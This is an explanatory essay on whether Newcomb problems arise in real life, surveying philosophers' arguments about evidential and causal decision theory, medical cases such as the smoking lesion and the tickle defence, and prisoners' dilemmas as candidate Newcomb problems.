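# Do Newcomb Problems Occur in Real Life? What Philosophers Have Argued

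## What a Newcomb problem is, and what would count as a real one

A Newcomb problem is a choice between two acts. One is better whatever the state of the world, but the other is evidence for a much better state, which neither act causes. The problem is named after William Newcomb, a Californian physicist who devised the original puzzle in the early 1960s. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the philosopher Robert Nozick heard it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party, wrote about it in his dissertation, and published an article on it in 1969. One journal called the result "Newcombmania". Most of the argument since then has been about what a person in such a situation should do, but a smaller group of philosophers has asked whether such situations ever occur.

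### The two boxes

In the case Nozick published, a being with an extraordinary record of predicting people's choices has prepared two boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1,000,000 if the being predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both. The being makes its prediction and fills the boxes before she chooses. Nozick made both boxes opaque. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright 2008) follows the later convention of making the $1,000 box transparent, which simplifies the description without changing the choice.

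| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box (one-boxing) | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes (two-boxing) | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick put the problem to friends and students. Nearly all of them found the answer obvious, but they seemed "to divide almost evenly on the problem", and each half thought the other silly. Spencer quotes Nozick's account in *Classical Philosophical Arguments*, in a review of *Newcomb's Problem*, a 2018 essay collection edited by Arif Ahmed.

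Decision theorists usually trace the split to two rules for working out what an act is worth. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose performance would be the best news. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act expected to have the best effects. Let A stand for an act, S₁, S₂ and so on for the possible states of the world, and V for how much the agent values an outcome. Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, another review of the collection, gives the two formulas:

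EDT: choose the act with the highest Σ Pr(Sᵢ | A) · V(Sᵢ & A)

CDT: choose the act with the highest Σ Pr(Sᵢ) · V(Sᵢ & A)

Pr(Sᵢ | A) is the probability of state Sᵢ given act A. The CDT formula has this simple form only when the acts don't affect the states, and in Newcomb's case they don't.

Schmidtz and Wright consider a predictor who is right 90% of the time. Given that the player one-boxes, the probability of the million is 0.9, so one-boxing is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000, or $900,000. Given that she two-boxes, the probability is 0.1, so two-boxing is worth 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000, or $101,000. According to EDT, she should therefore one-box.

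CDT uses a single probability for both acts, since nothing she does now can move money into the box or out of it. Call that probability x. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000x and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000x + $1,000, so two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead for every value of x. The dominance argument reaches the same conclusion with no probabilities at all. If the million is there, two-boxing pays $1,001,000 against $1,000,000; if it is not, two-boxing pays $1,000 against nothing. Dominance is the name for this relation, in which one act beats another in every possible state. As Schmidtz and Wright stress, it is a safe guide only when the act does not influence the state. (A student who reasons that she will either pass or fail, and that either way she would sooner not have studied, has overlooked this.)

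The predictor need not be close to infallible. Richard Jeffrey, whose 1965 book *The Logic of Decision* is the source of the EDT formula, calls near-perfect prediction a "red herring" in an undated chapter titled *Decision*. According to EDT, one-boxing is better whenever the choice shifts the probability of the million by more than $1,000 divided by $1,000,000, or a tenth of a percentage point. If the predictor is equally accurate with one-boxers and two-boxers, any accuracy above 50.05% is enough. Gallow's version uses an "evil genius" who is right 60% of the time. A real case can therefore involve a fairly weak correlation, provided the stakes are unequal enough.

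### Bermúdez's five conditions

José Luis Bermúdez, a contributor to Ahmed's collection, turned the example into a general definition. The blogger thiagovscoelho reproduces it in a post arguing that Newcomb's problem never happens. In the definition, A is the act that corresponds to one-boxing and B is the act that corresponds to two-boxing. S₁ is the good state and S₂ is the bad one. The payoffs of A in those states are a₁ and a₂, and the payoffs of B are b₁ and b₂.

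1. b₁ > a₁ and b₂ > a₂, so that B dominates A.
2. a₁ > b₂, so that A in the good state beats B in the bad state.
3. S₁ and S₂ are causally independent of both acts.
4. S₁ depends probabilistically on A, and S₂ on B.
5. EDT and CDT conflict: by EDT the agent should choose A, by CDT she should choose B.

The last condition does not follow from the first four. With Nozick's payoffs and a predictor who is right 50.01% of the time, the first four conditions hold, but the correlation is too weak to outweigh the $1,000. The player should therefore take both boxes according to both theories.

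Bermúdez also requires that the probabilities be the agent's own. Newcomb's problem, he writes in a note, is "supposed to be a first-person dilemma". The agent must be able to reason her way to each of the two recommendations, so she must know her own probabilities and preferences. A correlation between an act and an outcome in a population is therefore not enough. The two must still be correlated in the agent's own probabilities when she chooses. Bermúdez argues that her self-knowledge always removes this correlation, so the fifth condition fails in every real case. As Gallow observes, Bermúdez denies that the choices others offer as examples are Newcomb problems, not that people face them.

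### Four things "real" can mean

Someone who asks whether Newcomb problems occur may want to know whether they are common. According to Spencer, Robert Grafstein, another contributor to the collection, seems to believe that the world is full of them and that social scientists need the concept. Spencer himself says only that realistic ones "might arise" in monetary policy, elections and prisoner's dilemmas.

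Someone who doubts that Newcomb problems are common can still grant that one has happened. A single case would be enough to prove that they occur, but it would have to meet all five conditions. The fourth and fifth concern the agent's state of mind, which pay records and medical files do not show.

Whether someone could stage a Newcomb problem is a question for experimenters, and doing so would show little about whether elections or illness present such problems. The experiment would need a predictor who beats chance, a sum of money, and a player who believes the terms. Slezak (2013), in *Realizing Newcomb's Problem*, proposes an "easily realizable experiment", although his purpose is to support the view that the problem is logically defective.

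On the most permissive reading, an agent faces a Newcomb problem if she believes she does. Both formulas take the agent's own probabilities as inputs, so a false belief produces the same conflict as a true one. Gallow's example is a Calvinist facing a temptation. She believes that resisting makes it more likely that God has predestined her for heaven, though nothing she does can alter his past decision. Gallow notes that the theology may be wrong, but Calvinists regularly face this decision because they believe it. Schmidtz and Wright separate believers who think grace comes first and produces an urge to be devout from those who think devotion earns salvation. Only the first group has a Newcomb problem, because the second sees devotion as a cause of salvation.

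The blogger thiagovscoelho objects that a belief of this kind is never rational. On this argument, a player can know that the prediction will match her act only by inferring it from what the prediction was and what she will do, which she has not yet decided. This seems to overlook that past experience can also support the belief. Before she has chosen her order, a regular customer can be confident that the waiter will guess it, because he usually does. The blogger's fallback argument is that any law tying the prediction to the act would leave the player nothing to deliberate about, a worry that Jeffrey developed more carefully.

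### How much turns on the definition

Gallow shows that the contributors to Ahmed's volume mean very different things by "Newcomb's problem". James Joyce, a causal decision theorist, sets five conditions. The first is that each act has a corresponding brain state, and the agent is certain that she will perform the act if and only if she was in that state at an earlier time. The second is that she believes the prediction correlates with the brain state. Reuben Stern suggests that an agent who thinks she ought to take the extra money should also think that her choice may escape prediction. An agent who follows Stern fails Joyce's first two conditions, so by Joyce's definition she is not facing Newcomb's problem. Price and Liu (2018), in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, argue that the player should regard her choice as causing the earlier prediction. EDT and CDT then agree, so what Price and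 Liu call Newcomb's problem is by definition not one for Joyce or Bermúdez.

Suppose a player faces real boxes and a predictor who is right 60% of the time, and she thinks her choice probably follows from whatever the predictor measured. Bermúdez would ask whether her choice still gives her evidence about what is in the box. Joyce's conditions exclude her because she is not certain of the link between her choice and her brain state. Bermúdez and Joyce could therefore agree on every fact about her and still disagree about whether she is in a Newcomb problem.

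### Three denials in principle

The Oxford philosopher J. L. Mackie gave the flattest denial that a Newcomb problem could occur. In *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation* (1977), he describes a "seer" who has correctly predicted the choice of everyone who has played so far. He writes that the paradoxical situation "in its intended interpretation" is "of a kind that simply cannot occur" (quoted by thiagovscoelho).

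The qualification about the intended interpretation matters. A showman could offer two boxes and build up a perfect record, but a player who sees the record will wonder how he does it, and one obvious answer is a trick that lets him adjust the box after she chooses. The philosopher McKay, whom Slezak (2005) discusses in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, suggests that such a player could come to suspect "some very cleverly arranged cheating". If she gives a probability c to the hypothesis that her choice controls the contents, then even by CDT she should one-box once c × $1,000,000 exceeds $1,000, which means once c is above one in a thousand. With Mackie's smaller prize, the threshold is one in ten. A predictor with too good a record can therefore remove the conflict between the theories by making the player suspect a trick.

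Causalists answer Mackie that prediction does not require magic. Simon Burgess, following Ellery Eells, supposes that the predictor scans the player's brain, and that the state of her brain produces both the prediction and, later, her choice. Her brain state is then a common cause, a factor that produces two things which do not cause each other, and she has no control over what is in the box. Slezak replies that the only brain state that matters is the one at the moment of decision, which nobody can have scanned beforehand. After any earlier scan, she might still decide the other way. This is a serious difficulty for a predictor who is never wrong, but a scanner that is right 60% of the time can allow for such changes, and that accuracy is more than enough for a Newcomb problem. Mackie's denial is therefore persuasive about infallible predictors but much less so about modestly accurate ones.

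In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (2011), Huw Price questions the causal description of the case, drawing on the philosophy of chance. If a crystal ball reliably showed how coin tosses would land, one could say either that rational belief no longer matched the chances or that the chances were peculiar. Price prefers the second description, and he likewise calls Newcomb problems "cases in which causation is strange". On his view, an agent who really has evidence that one-boxing goes with the million should count her choice as bringing the million about.

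In more realistic cases, Price sides with the causalists and argues that evidentialists should too, because the apparent evidence in those cases gives the agent no reason to act on it. So he is not claiming that every correlation is a causal link.

Price and Liu argue the point with an example from Michael Dummett. A man discovers that an envelope never contains a bill if he says "Click!" before opening it, and he can find no ordinary explanation. Suppose saying the word costs him tuppence. Staying silent dominates, since the bill is either in the envelope or not, yet those who pay do better over the years. A causalist who calls the payment irrational needs a test for causation. She may insist that causes never come later than their effects, but then she has to explain why a rule about time order should govern what it makes sense to do. Or she may define a cause as whatever it makes sense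 to do for the sake of the effect. In that case she cannot cite the absence of causation to prove that paying makes no sense.

One causalist answer is that if the man had kept quiet, the envelope would still have held no bill and he would be tuppence richer. Price and Liu respond that this "would" is as much in dispute as the word "cause". Spencer sketches a reply that does not start from causation. On this account, a rational agent maximises her expectation of an option's actual value, which is the value that would result if she chose it. Two-boxing would yield more whatever the box contains, so the account explains the link between dominance and rationality. Spencer leaves open whether that account of value is defensible. More important for whether Newcomb problems exist, Price and Liu concede that the full reconciliation of EDT and CDT is one side of a terminological choice. On the other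 side, the two theories still diverge in some cases, and EDT takes precedence. Those cases are Newcomb problems by Bermúdez's test, so Price's view rules out Newcomb problems only for someone who also accepts his wider use of "cause".

Jeffrey came to think that a Newcomb problem is not a decision at all. He had earlier accepted such problems as genuine and two-boxing as correct, and says so in a note to the chapter. His complaint is that they are "ill posed as decision problems" because they contain too much information. Let p be the probability that the box is empty given that the player takes both, and p′ the probability that it is empty given that she takes one. Let q be the probability that she takes both given that it is empty. These three numbers determine the odds that she takes both boxes:

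Pr(both) / Pr(one) = q p′ / ((1 − q) p)

If p and q are 0.9 and p′ is 0.1, the odds that she takes both boxes are even. If q is raised to 0.99, they are 11 to 1. The description of the problem therefore fixes how likely she is to take both before she has begun to think. In an ordinary decision, p and p′ stay fixed while q varies with her inclinations. A description that leaves out q can avoid this particular objection. Schmidtz and Wright, crediting Isaac Levi, note that "right 90% of the time" can describe either kind of probability and that neither follows from the other.

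Jeffrey has a second argument, which does not depend on fixing q. Suppose the player and the predictor each draw a ticket from the same urn, marked "1" or "2" for the number of boxes, and the player does not know the mix. At the outset, the probability that the opaque box is empty is 2/3 if she draws a "2" and 1/3 if she draws a "1". The mix represents the sort of chooser she is. As she deliberates, she grows surer of it and so learns less about the predictor's draw from her own. The gap between the two probabilities is 1/(t + 3), where t measures how far her deliberation has gone. At t = 997, which Jeffrey supposes she reaches in about a minute, the gap is one thousandth, the break-even point for Nozick's payoffs. Beyond that, she should two-box even by EDT. Such a player is discovering what she has already decided. Jeffrey compares Newcomb problems to Escher's staircase, on which an unbroken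 climb leads back to the starting point though no single step looks wrong, and he repeats the comparison in his book *Subjective Probability* (2004).

*Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (Joyce 2007) gives the causalist reply. An agent's beliefs about what she is about to do are so closely tied to the immediate causes of her act that she can create evidence strong enough to outweigh any earlier correlation. A player who hears that the odds are even, and then resolves to take both boxes, no longer thinks the odds are even. She was free to choose despite the statistics, and Joyce concludes that Newcomb problems are genuine decisions and genuine counterexamples to EDT. This answers the objection about fixed odds. It is a weaker reply to the urn case, where the player's act stops being informative because she has come to know herself, not because she lacks freedom. How well real people know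 themselves by the time they act is a question for psychology.

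## Medical cases and the argument from self-knowledge

Self-knowledge matters most in medical Newcomb problems, where a hidden bodily condition causes both a behaviour and a disease. These cases need no predictor and involve familiar things like illness and inherited traits, so they looked like the best candidates for a Newcomb problem outside a thought experiment.

### Nozick's inherited disease

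Nozick included a medical case in his 1969 article. A man knows that his father was one of two men. One died of an inheritable disease that is genetically linked to a leaning towards academic life, and the other did not. The son is choosing a career and, other things being equal, would rather be an academic than an athlete. But he reasons that he is less likely to be the sick man's child if he goes into athletics. Schmidtz and Wright, who call him Joe, report that Nozick thought it would be wild to decide on that basis. Joe's choice can't change who his father was, and academic life is better for him whichever man it was, yet choosing athletics seems to be better news about his father.

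Nozick doubted his own example. In a note to the article, he observed that preferring academic life should be just as strong evidence of the inherited leaning as choosing it. Joe already knows that he prefers academic life, so if he takes up athletics only because doing so would be good news, his choice does little to show that he lacks the gene.

Nozick thought that repairing the example would require a leaning that a person could detect only from his parents' genes or his actual decisions, not from his own preferences. The leaning would also have to be unlikely in anyone who decided against academic life, even someone who did so purely on evidential grounds. Nozick admitted that it was unclear how "the details are to be coherently worked out". Later philosophers have mostly argued about whether any medical case can meet these two requirements.

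### Fisher's hypothesis and the smoking lesion

The best-known medical case goes back to the statistician R. A. Fisher. In the 1950s, as evidence linking cigarettes to lung cancer grew, he suggested that a genetic factor might cause both smoking and lung cancer. Smoking does cause cancer, so the case that philosophers built on his suggestion, known as the smoking lesion, is hypothetical. In it, the agent believes that a gene or lesion causes both smoking and cancer, and that smoking itself is harmless. She slightly prefers smoking to not smoking and strongly prefers not getting cancer.

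Schmidtz and Wright give the case the same payoffs as Newcomb's boxes, with K as the pleasure of smoking and M as the value of avoiding cancer. Smoking adds K whether or not the agent will get cancer, so it dominates abstaining, and CDT tells her to smoke. EDT appears to tell her to abstain, because smoking would be evidence that she has the gene. Wolfgang Schwarz notes in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a commentary on a book by Arif Ahmed, that almost everyone thinks this advice is wrong. That made the case useful to causalists. People disagree about the two boxes, but hardly anyone thinks a person should give up a harmless pleasure to avoid receiving bad news.

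CDT would recommend smoking to a real smoker only if she were extremely confident that Fisher was right. Schmidtz and Wright stress that the answer seems obvious only because the story stipulates that smoking does no harm. A small doubt is enough to change CDT's recommendation, as it is for a player who suspects that her choice controls the boxes. If M is a thousand times K, CDT recommends abstaining once she gives more than a one-in-a-thousand chance to the hypothesis that smoking always causes cancer. A smoker in the 1950s could hardly have put the chance that low. So even if Fisher's hypothesis had been true, she would probably not have faced a Newcomb problem, since both theories would have recommended that she stop.

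### The tickle defence

Evidentialists can also deny that EDT recommends abstaining. Ellery Eells developed the standard argument for this, the tickle defence, in 1982. On this argument, the gene probably leads people to smoke by giving them an urge, and people can usually tell whether they have an urge. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, traces the name to a thought experiment in which a player feels a tickle in his left little finger if and only if the million is in the box. Once he has noticed the tickle, or its absence, his choice gives him no further evidence about the money.

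An invented population of 1,000 people illustrates the effect. Of the 200 who carry the gene, 180 feel the urge to smoke, compared with 80 of the 800 who don't carry it. Among both carriers and non-carriers, 75% of people with the urge smoke, and 10% of people without it do.

| | Carriers | Non-carriers | Share with the gene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urge, smokes | 135 | 60 | 69% |
| Urge, does not smoke | 45 | 20 | 69% |
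| No urge, smokes | 2 | 72 | 3% |
| No urge, does not smoke | 18 | 648 | 3% |
| All smokers | 137 | 132 | 51% |
| All non-smokers | 63 | 668 | 9% |

A doctor who knows only whether someone smokes should put the chance that they carry the gene at 51% for a smoker and 9% for a non-smoker. Suppose that every carrier gets cancer and nobody else does. Under EDT, a person who used those two figures should abstain if she valued avoiding cancer more than about 2.4 times as much as smoking.

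But she knows whether she feels the urge, and the doctor doesn't. Her chance of carrying the gene is 69% if she feels the urge and 3% if she doesn't, whether or not she smokes. Her choice therefore gives her no further evidence about the gene, so EDT agrees with CDT that she should smoke if she would enjoy it.

Eells's own version does not depend on a felt craving. He argued that a common cause can influence a decision only through the agent's beliefs and desires, since those are what determine the act in both theories. Khan sets out the steps. Let A be the act, C the common cause, S the state (here, cancer) and T a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires, known as a "metatickle". Given T, the common cause makes no difference to what she does:

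P(A | T & C) = P(A | T & not-C)

An agent who knows her own mind gives T a probability of 1, so for her P(A | C) = P(A | not-C). Independence is symmetric, so P(C | A) = P(C | not-A). Her act was evidence about cancer only because it was evidence about C, so P(S | A & T) = P(S | T). In the usual terminology, T "screens off" the act from the state.

The argument would fail if the common cause altered the agent's way of deciding as well as what she wanted. Eells replied that the agent will think any such influence negligible compared with her training, her genetic make-up and whatever else made her rational. This reply is reasonable for a gene that causes cancer, but harder to accept for a predictor who has studied how she makes decisions.

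### Ahmed's realistic cases

In *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed (2014) uses the tickle defence as part of a book-length case for EDT. According to Paul Weirich's (2015) review of the same title, Ahmed considers EDT simpler than CDT because it does not rely on information about causes. A realistic case in which following EDT was plainly a mistake would count heavily against EDT. In chapter 4, Ahmed examines the proposed cases and rejects nearly all of them, though he accepts some prisoners' dilemmas.

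Ahmed begins with what he calls "remedial" cases, which he draws from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl objected that a follower of EDT would shun remedies, because needing one is bad news. She would not visit a doctor, since people who visit doctors are more likely to be ill, and she would not hurry to work after oversleeping. Ahmed does not accept these as Newcomb problems, again because of screening off. The patient goes to the doctor because she is in pain. Given the pain, going is no further sign of illness, and it may get her treated. Similarly, the worker has already seen the clock, so hurrying is no further sign that she is late. These cases are easier for evidentialists to answer than the smoking lesion, because the patient and the worker don't need any insight into their own motives.

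Ahmed's argument about the medical cases relies on two assumptions. The first, "mental causation", is that the hidden condition produces the act only through the agent's current beliefs and desires. The second, "transparency", is that she knows those beliefs and desires well enough that the act gives her no new evidence about the condition. He supports mental causation with the example of addictive drugs, which change what people want by affecting the brain's reward pathway.

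Bas van Fraassen suggested a variant involving mental causation, in which the gene also affects whether a person who intends to smoke does so. Suppose that in the invented population 85% of carriers with the urge smoke, but only 52.5% of non-carriers with the urge do. As before, 195 of the 260 people with the urge smoke, but 153 of those smokers are now carriers. Among people who feel the urge, 78% of smokers and 42% of non-smokers have the gene, so knowing about the urge no longer removes the correlation between the gene and smoking.

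Ahmed replies that such an agent is choosing whether to *try* to smoke, not whether to smoke, and the gene interferes only after she has chosen. Trying is no evidence of the gene, so under EDT she should try. Schwarz agrees, and the reply does seem to deal with any condition that acts only between the decision and the movement of the hand.

### How much self-knowledge the defence needs

Transparency is the weaker of Ahmed's assumptions. David Lewis, who favoured CDT, doubted that people know their own motives well enough, and he saw no reason to restrict decision theory to those who do. People can also act on unconscious desires.

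In the invented population, even a little doubt brings the conflict back. Someone who is 90% sure that she feels the urge would still learn something about it from her own act. For her, the gene is 18 percentage points more likely if she smokes than if she doesn't. At 99%, the difference is still about two points, which is enough for EDT to recommend abstaining if she values avoiding cancer more than about 45 times as much as smoking, as most people presumably would. With stakes this unequal, the defence works only if she is almost certain about her own urges.

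Ahmed suggests, citing Paul Horwich, that someone who did not know her own credences and utilities could not apply a decision theory. Schwarz calls this confused because decision theory requires only that an agent choose the act that is best by her beliefs and desires, and she might do that reliably while knowing nothing about them. He adds that, according to many popular psychological theories, people act on desires they are unaware of.

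Ahmed also suggests that the agent could gain the missing knowledge by deliberating, because she discovers her desire to smoke as she becomes confident that she will. Schwarz objects that this discovery comes either too late or too early. Once she is certain that she will smoke, she has already made up her mind. If she is only fairly confident, learning that she will smoke would still be bad news.

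Schwarz's objection works if the agent learns only how likely she is to smoke, because the figures of 51% and 9% then stay the same however confident she becomes. But deliberation could also reveal the urge itself. In Jeffrey's urn example, the player learned what sort of chooser she was, and this made the correlation too weak to matter before she was certain what she would do.

Brian Skyrms built models of this process in which an agent keeps revising the probability that she will perform an act, at a rate proportional to the difference between the expected utilities of her options. She may reach a point of balance before she is certain which one she will choose. Simon Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, notes that others have used such models against the tickle defence. He argues that the defence works if rational deliberation is adequately understood, though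 he calls his proposal modest. His agent arrives at a full description of her beliefs and desires by deliberating, so she does not need one at the outset.

Khan finds that Huttegger's method leads to two-boxing in Newcomb's problem whatever the details of the tickle. The method is less successful in "Death in Damascus", where a woman must stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death has probably predicted her choice. There the outcome of deliberation depends on the details of the tickle. This is a problem for anyone who wants EDT and CDT to agree in every case, but it matters less for whether Newcomb problems exist, because neither staying nor fleeing dominates. The models leave open whether people deliberate in anything like this way.

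### A weaker argument, and Schwarz's revised case

Ahmed has another argument that requires less self-knowledge. Suppose EDT advises the agent not to smoke. Suppose also that she knows smoking would be worse news than abstaining, and that if she abstains, it will be for that reason. Then abstaining is evidence only that she responds to bad news, as a follower of EDT would, and gives her no evidence about the gene. But then smoking gives her no evidence about the gene either, so it is not worse news than abstaining, which contradicts the supposition. Nozick had noticed much the same thing about the man who becomes an athlete on evidential grounds.

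The argument works only if carriers and non-carriers are equally likely to abstain for this reason. Schwarz, who says he isn't sure he entirely follows the argument, describes a case in which they aren't equally likely to do so. In "Smoking Lesion 2", the agent believes that the gene separately causes cancer and a desire to smoke so strong that carriers would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. Non-carriers have at most a weak desire to smoke. The agent doesn't know that she is a non-carrier. She slightly prefers smoking and strongly prefers to avoid cancer.

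She is convinced that every carrier ends up smoking, so abstaining would be excellent news. EDT therefore recommends abstaining, while CDT recommends smoking. Ahmed's argument doesn't apply, because she doesn't know that smoking would be worse news by her own standards, since if she were a carrier, she would prefer smoking even with the cancer.

The case looks acceptable to Schwarz, though he is "not fully convinced" that it is coherent. He needs only a coherent case, because he is asking whether EDT can give bad advice. The case looks much weaker as a candidate for a real Newcomb problem, because the agent has to be unsure whether she has a practically irresistible craving, and cravings that strong are among the easiest desires to notice. Her ignorance would be easier to believe if the desire were milder, but then some carriers would abstain, and abstaining would be less reassuring. A small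 correlation can still be enough when the stakes are this unequal, so Schwarz's case can't be dismissed as impossible. But neither he nor Ahmed identifies an actual disease that works this way.

### Bermúdez's extension

Eells meant the tickle defence to protect EDT from counterexamples. Gallow points out that Bermúdez uses a closely related argument to show that there are no Newcomb problems. Bermúdez makes the argument in "Does Newcomb's Problem Actually Exist?", the opening chapter of Ahmed's *Newcomb's Problem*.

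Bermúdez holds that an agent in a Newcomb problem must know her own probabilities and preferences, and must also know that she maximises expected utility. In the smoking case, she therefore already knows that she likes the idea of smoking. Critics of the tickle defence call this self-knowledge unrealistic, but Bermúdez thinks no one can face a Newcomb problem without it. An agent who has it learns nothing about the gene from her act, so Pr(Sᵢ | A) equals Pr(Sᵢ) in every state, and evidential and causal decision theory agree.

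This is a good answer to Schwarz's revised case. The woman in that case does not know her own payoffs, so she can't work out both recommendations, and by Bermúdez's definition she does not face a Newcomb problem.

The answer is less convincing for Newcomb's original boxes. Every player prefers more money to less, whatever the prediction was, so a player cannot infer the prediction from knowing that she has this preference. The predictor may have based the prediction on how she reasons about the choice. She cannot work out how she reasons just from knowing that she maximises expected utility, because EDT and CDT define expected utility differently. She would have to know which theory she follows, and what it will lead her to choose, before she has finished deliberating. Bermúdez therefore needs either Eells's further claim that the common cause does not affect how the agent decides, or an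 agent who can foresee the result of her own reasoning.

Bermúdez's argument also requires an ideal agent. Spencer takes its conclusion to be that an *ideal* agent cannot face a Newcomb problem, and notes that every other contributor to the volume argues or assumes that such problems are possible. Bermúdez defends the assumptions about self-knowledge as necessary idealisations. But a real person can calculate both recommendations from a rough idea of her preferences and still be unsure enough of her motives to learn something from what she does. If that is enough for a Newcomb problem, the 99% case above is one. If a Newcomb problem requires perfect self-knowledge, real people never face one, but largely because the definition excludes them.

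The failure of the medical cases gives Bermúdez some support. Nozick invented his disease and then doubted that the example worked, and Fisher's hypothesis was false. Even in the hypothetical versions, people can usually feel the desire through which the gene is supposed to act. But this gives us reason to expect failure only in cases where a hidden cause works through desires that people can recognise. Ahmed uses the tickle defence against medical cases and still accepts some prisoners' dilemmas as Newcomb problems, in which two players may be alike in how they reason as well as in what they want.

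## Prisoners' dilemmas, elections and other everyday candidates

Philosophers have looked for real Newcomb problems in the prisoners' dilemma, where two people who reason alike may each take their own choice as a clue to what the other will do. In the usual story, two suspects in separate cells must each decide whether to confess. Each does better by confessing ("defecting") whatever the other does, yet both do better if both stay silent ("cooperate") than if both confess. Nozick described a dilemma between twins in his 1969 article. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, went further and argued that every prisoners' dilemma is "two Newcomb Problems side by side, one per prisoner".

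### Lewis's argument

Lewis replaces the prison sentences with money. Two players sit apart, each with $1,000 that they can take or leave. If a player leaves the $1,000, the other player receives $1,000,000. One player's payoffs are as follows.

| | Other player leaves his $1,000 | Other player takes his $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave her $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take her $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

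The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but they depend on the other player's choice instead of a prediction. Taking the $1,000 dominates leaving it. But if both players take it, each gets $1,000 instead of the $1,000,000 they would have had if both had left it.

To show that the other player's choice can stand in for a prediction, Lewis first points out that a prediction can come before, during or after the player's own choice, as long as she can't affect it. He adds that no one has to actually make a prediction, as long as her million depends on a "potentially predictive process", meaning one whose result would justify a prediction about her. For example, a computer could run the process and send a pulse to a machine that pays out the money.

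The best process of this kind is simulation, in which someone builds a replica of the player, puts it in a replica of her situation and sees what it does. Lewis allows many sorts of replica, from an atom-for-atom duplicate to beads on an abacus, and some are much more reliable than others. The easiest replica to find is another person facing the same choice, such as the other player. So whether she gets her million depends on what a replica of her does, though probably a poor replica.

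Lewis would take the $1,000 in both Newcomb's problem and the prisoners' dilemma, however alike the players are. Some people refused to draw lessons from "goofball cases" unlike real decisions. Lewis replied that prisoners' dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life".

### How alike the players have to be

A poor replica is good enough for Lewis because the predictive process need only be slightly better than chance, as in the original Newcomb problem. He measures its quality by average estimated reliability, which is the agent's confidence that the process predicts her act correctly, averaged over her two possible acts.

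Let M be the larger prize and K the smaller. Let a be her probability that the other player takes his money given that she takes hers, and b her probability that he leaves his given that she leaves hers. According to EDT, leaving the money is worth bM, and taking it is worth (1 − a)M + K. Leaving it is better only if a + b is greater than 1 + K/M. If r stands for K/M, dividing by two gives Lewis's threshold:

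(a + b)/2 > (1 + r)/2

CDT recommends taking the money whatever a and b are, so the theories disagree only when her choice shifts the probability that the other player cooperates by more than r.

| Smaller prize | Larger prize | r | Reliability needed | Shift needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.001 | above 0.5005 | 0.1 percentage points |
| $400 | $1,000 | 0.4 | above 0.70 | 40 percentage points |
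| $1,000 | $1,100 | 0.91 | above 0.955 | 91 percentage points |

The first row assumes that the player values a million dollars a thousand times as much as a thousand dollars. Lewis notes that r is somewhat higher if each extra dollar matters less than the one before.

Everyday dilemmas often look more like the second row. Suppose two strangers share a hostel kitchen for one night. Skipping the washing-up saves each of them $4 worth of effort, and each would pay $10 for the other to do it. EDT recommends washing up only if a guest's own choice raises the probability that the other washes up by more than 40 percentage points, say from 25% to 70%, and few people could believe that about a stranger.

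The prison sentences can also mean that a prisoners' dilemma is a Newcomb problem only if the suspects' choices are strongly correlated. In Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a suspect gets five years if both she and her partner confess, one year if neither does, eight if only her partner confesses and none if only she does. She is 80% confident that her partner will choose as she does. By EDT's calculation, her expected sentence is 2.4 years if she stays silent and 4 if she confesses, so she should stay silent, while CDT recommends confessing. With these sentences, the theories disagree only if her confidence is above two thirds.

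Lewis knew that EDT and CDT don't conflict in many prisoners' dilemmas. In a footnote, he says there is no conflict if the players are unlike, if they tend to choose at random, or if the payoffs make r high. He thought that even such a "non-problem" could fairly be called a version of Newcomb's problem because it has the same structure. It isn't one by Bermúdez's definition, since EDT and CDT favor the same option. So even if prisoners' dilemmas are as common as Lewis says, conflicts between the two theories may be rare.

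Being sure that the other player will do the same thing isn't enough either. Suppose a player is 99% sure that she will defect and, for unrelated reasons, 99% sure that the other player will. She is then about 98% sure that they will act alike. But if she cooperated, she would still expect him to defect, so her average estimated reliability is only 0.5. Cases like this support Sobel's claim in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas* that only some prisoners' dilemmas are pairs of Newcomb problems. They do not refute Lewis's threshold, because it depends on what the player expects given each of her acts.

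### Repeated dilemmas and reasons for cooperating

Many everyday dilemmas also recur between the same parties. Woodward (2006), in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, takes examples from the political scientist Robert Axelrod, including countries deciding on trade barriers, legislators deciding whether to back each other's bills, and two rival manufacturers setting prices. Woodward concludes that these are not one-off Newcomb problems and that defecting every time is not in a player's interest.

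The repetition matters because a manufacturer that cuts its price today may provoke its rival into doing the same tomorrow. The good state is then no longer causally independent of the act, and a causal decision theorist can recommend cooperation for its effect on the rival's later behaviour. Woodward's objection removes many of Lewis's everyday examples, but it doesn't apply to strangers who will never meet again. It is also weaker for a fishing ground with thousands of users, where one boat's catch is too small for the others to react to.

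The fact that people cooperate also doesn't show that they treat their choices as evidence. Hurley, in *Newcomb's problem, prisoners' dilemma, and collective action*, suggests that cooperation appeals to people because together they have the causal power to bring about an outcome they agree on. Someone who cooperates for this reason is thinking about what "we" can achieve, and she need not believe that her own choice is evidence of her partner's.

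Ahmed still accepts some one-off prisoners' dilemmas as Newcomb problems, because the players may be alike in how they reason or how they turn a decision into action. A player can't observe these traits in herself as easily as she can observe a desire. He also cites the "false consensus effect", the tendency to treat one's own preferences as a guide to how common they are. He argues that this need not be irrational, despite the name, because a person belongs to the population whose preferences she is estimating.

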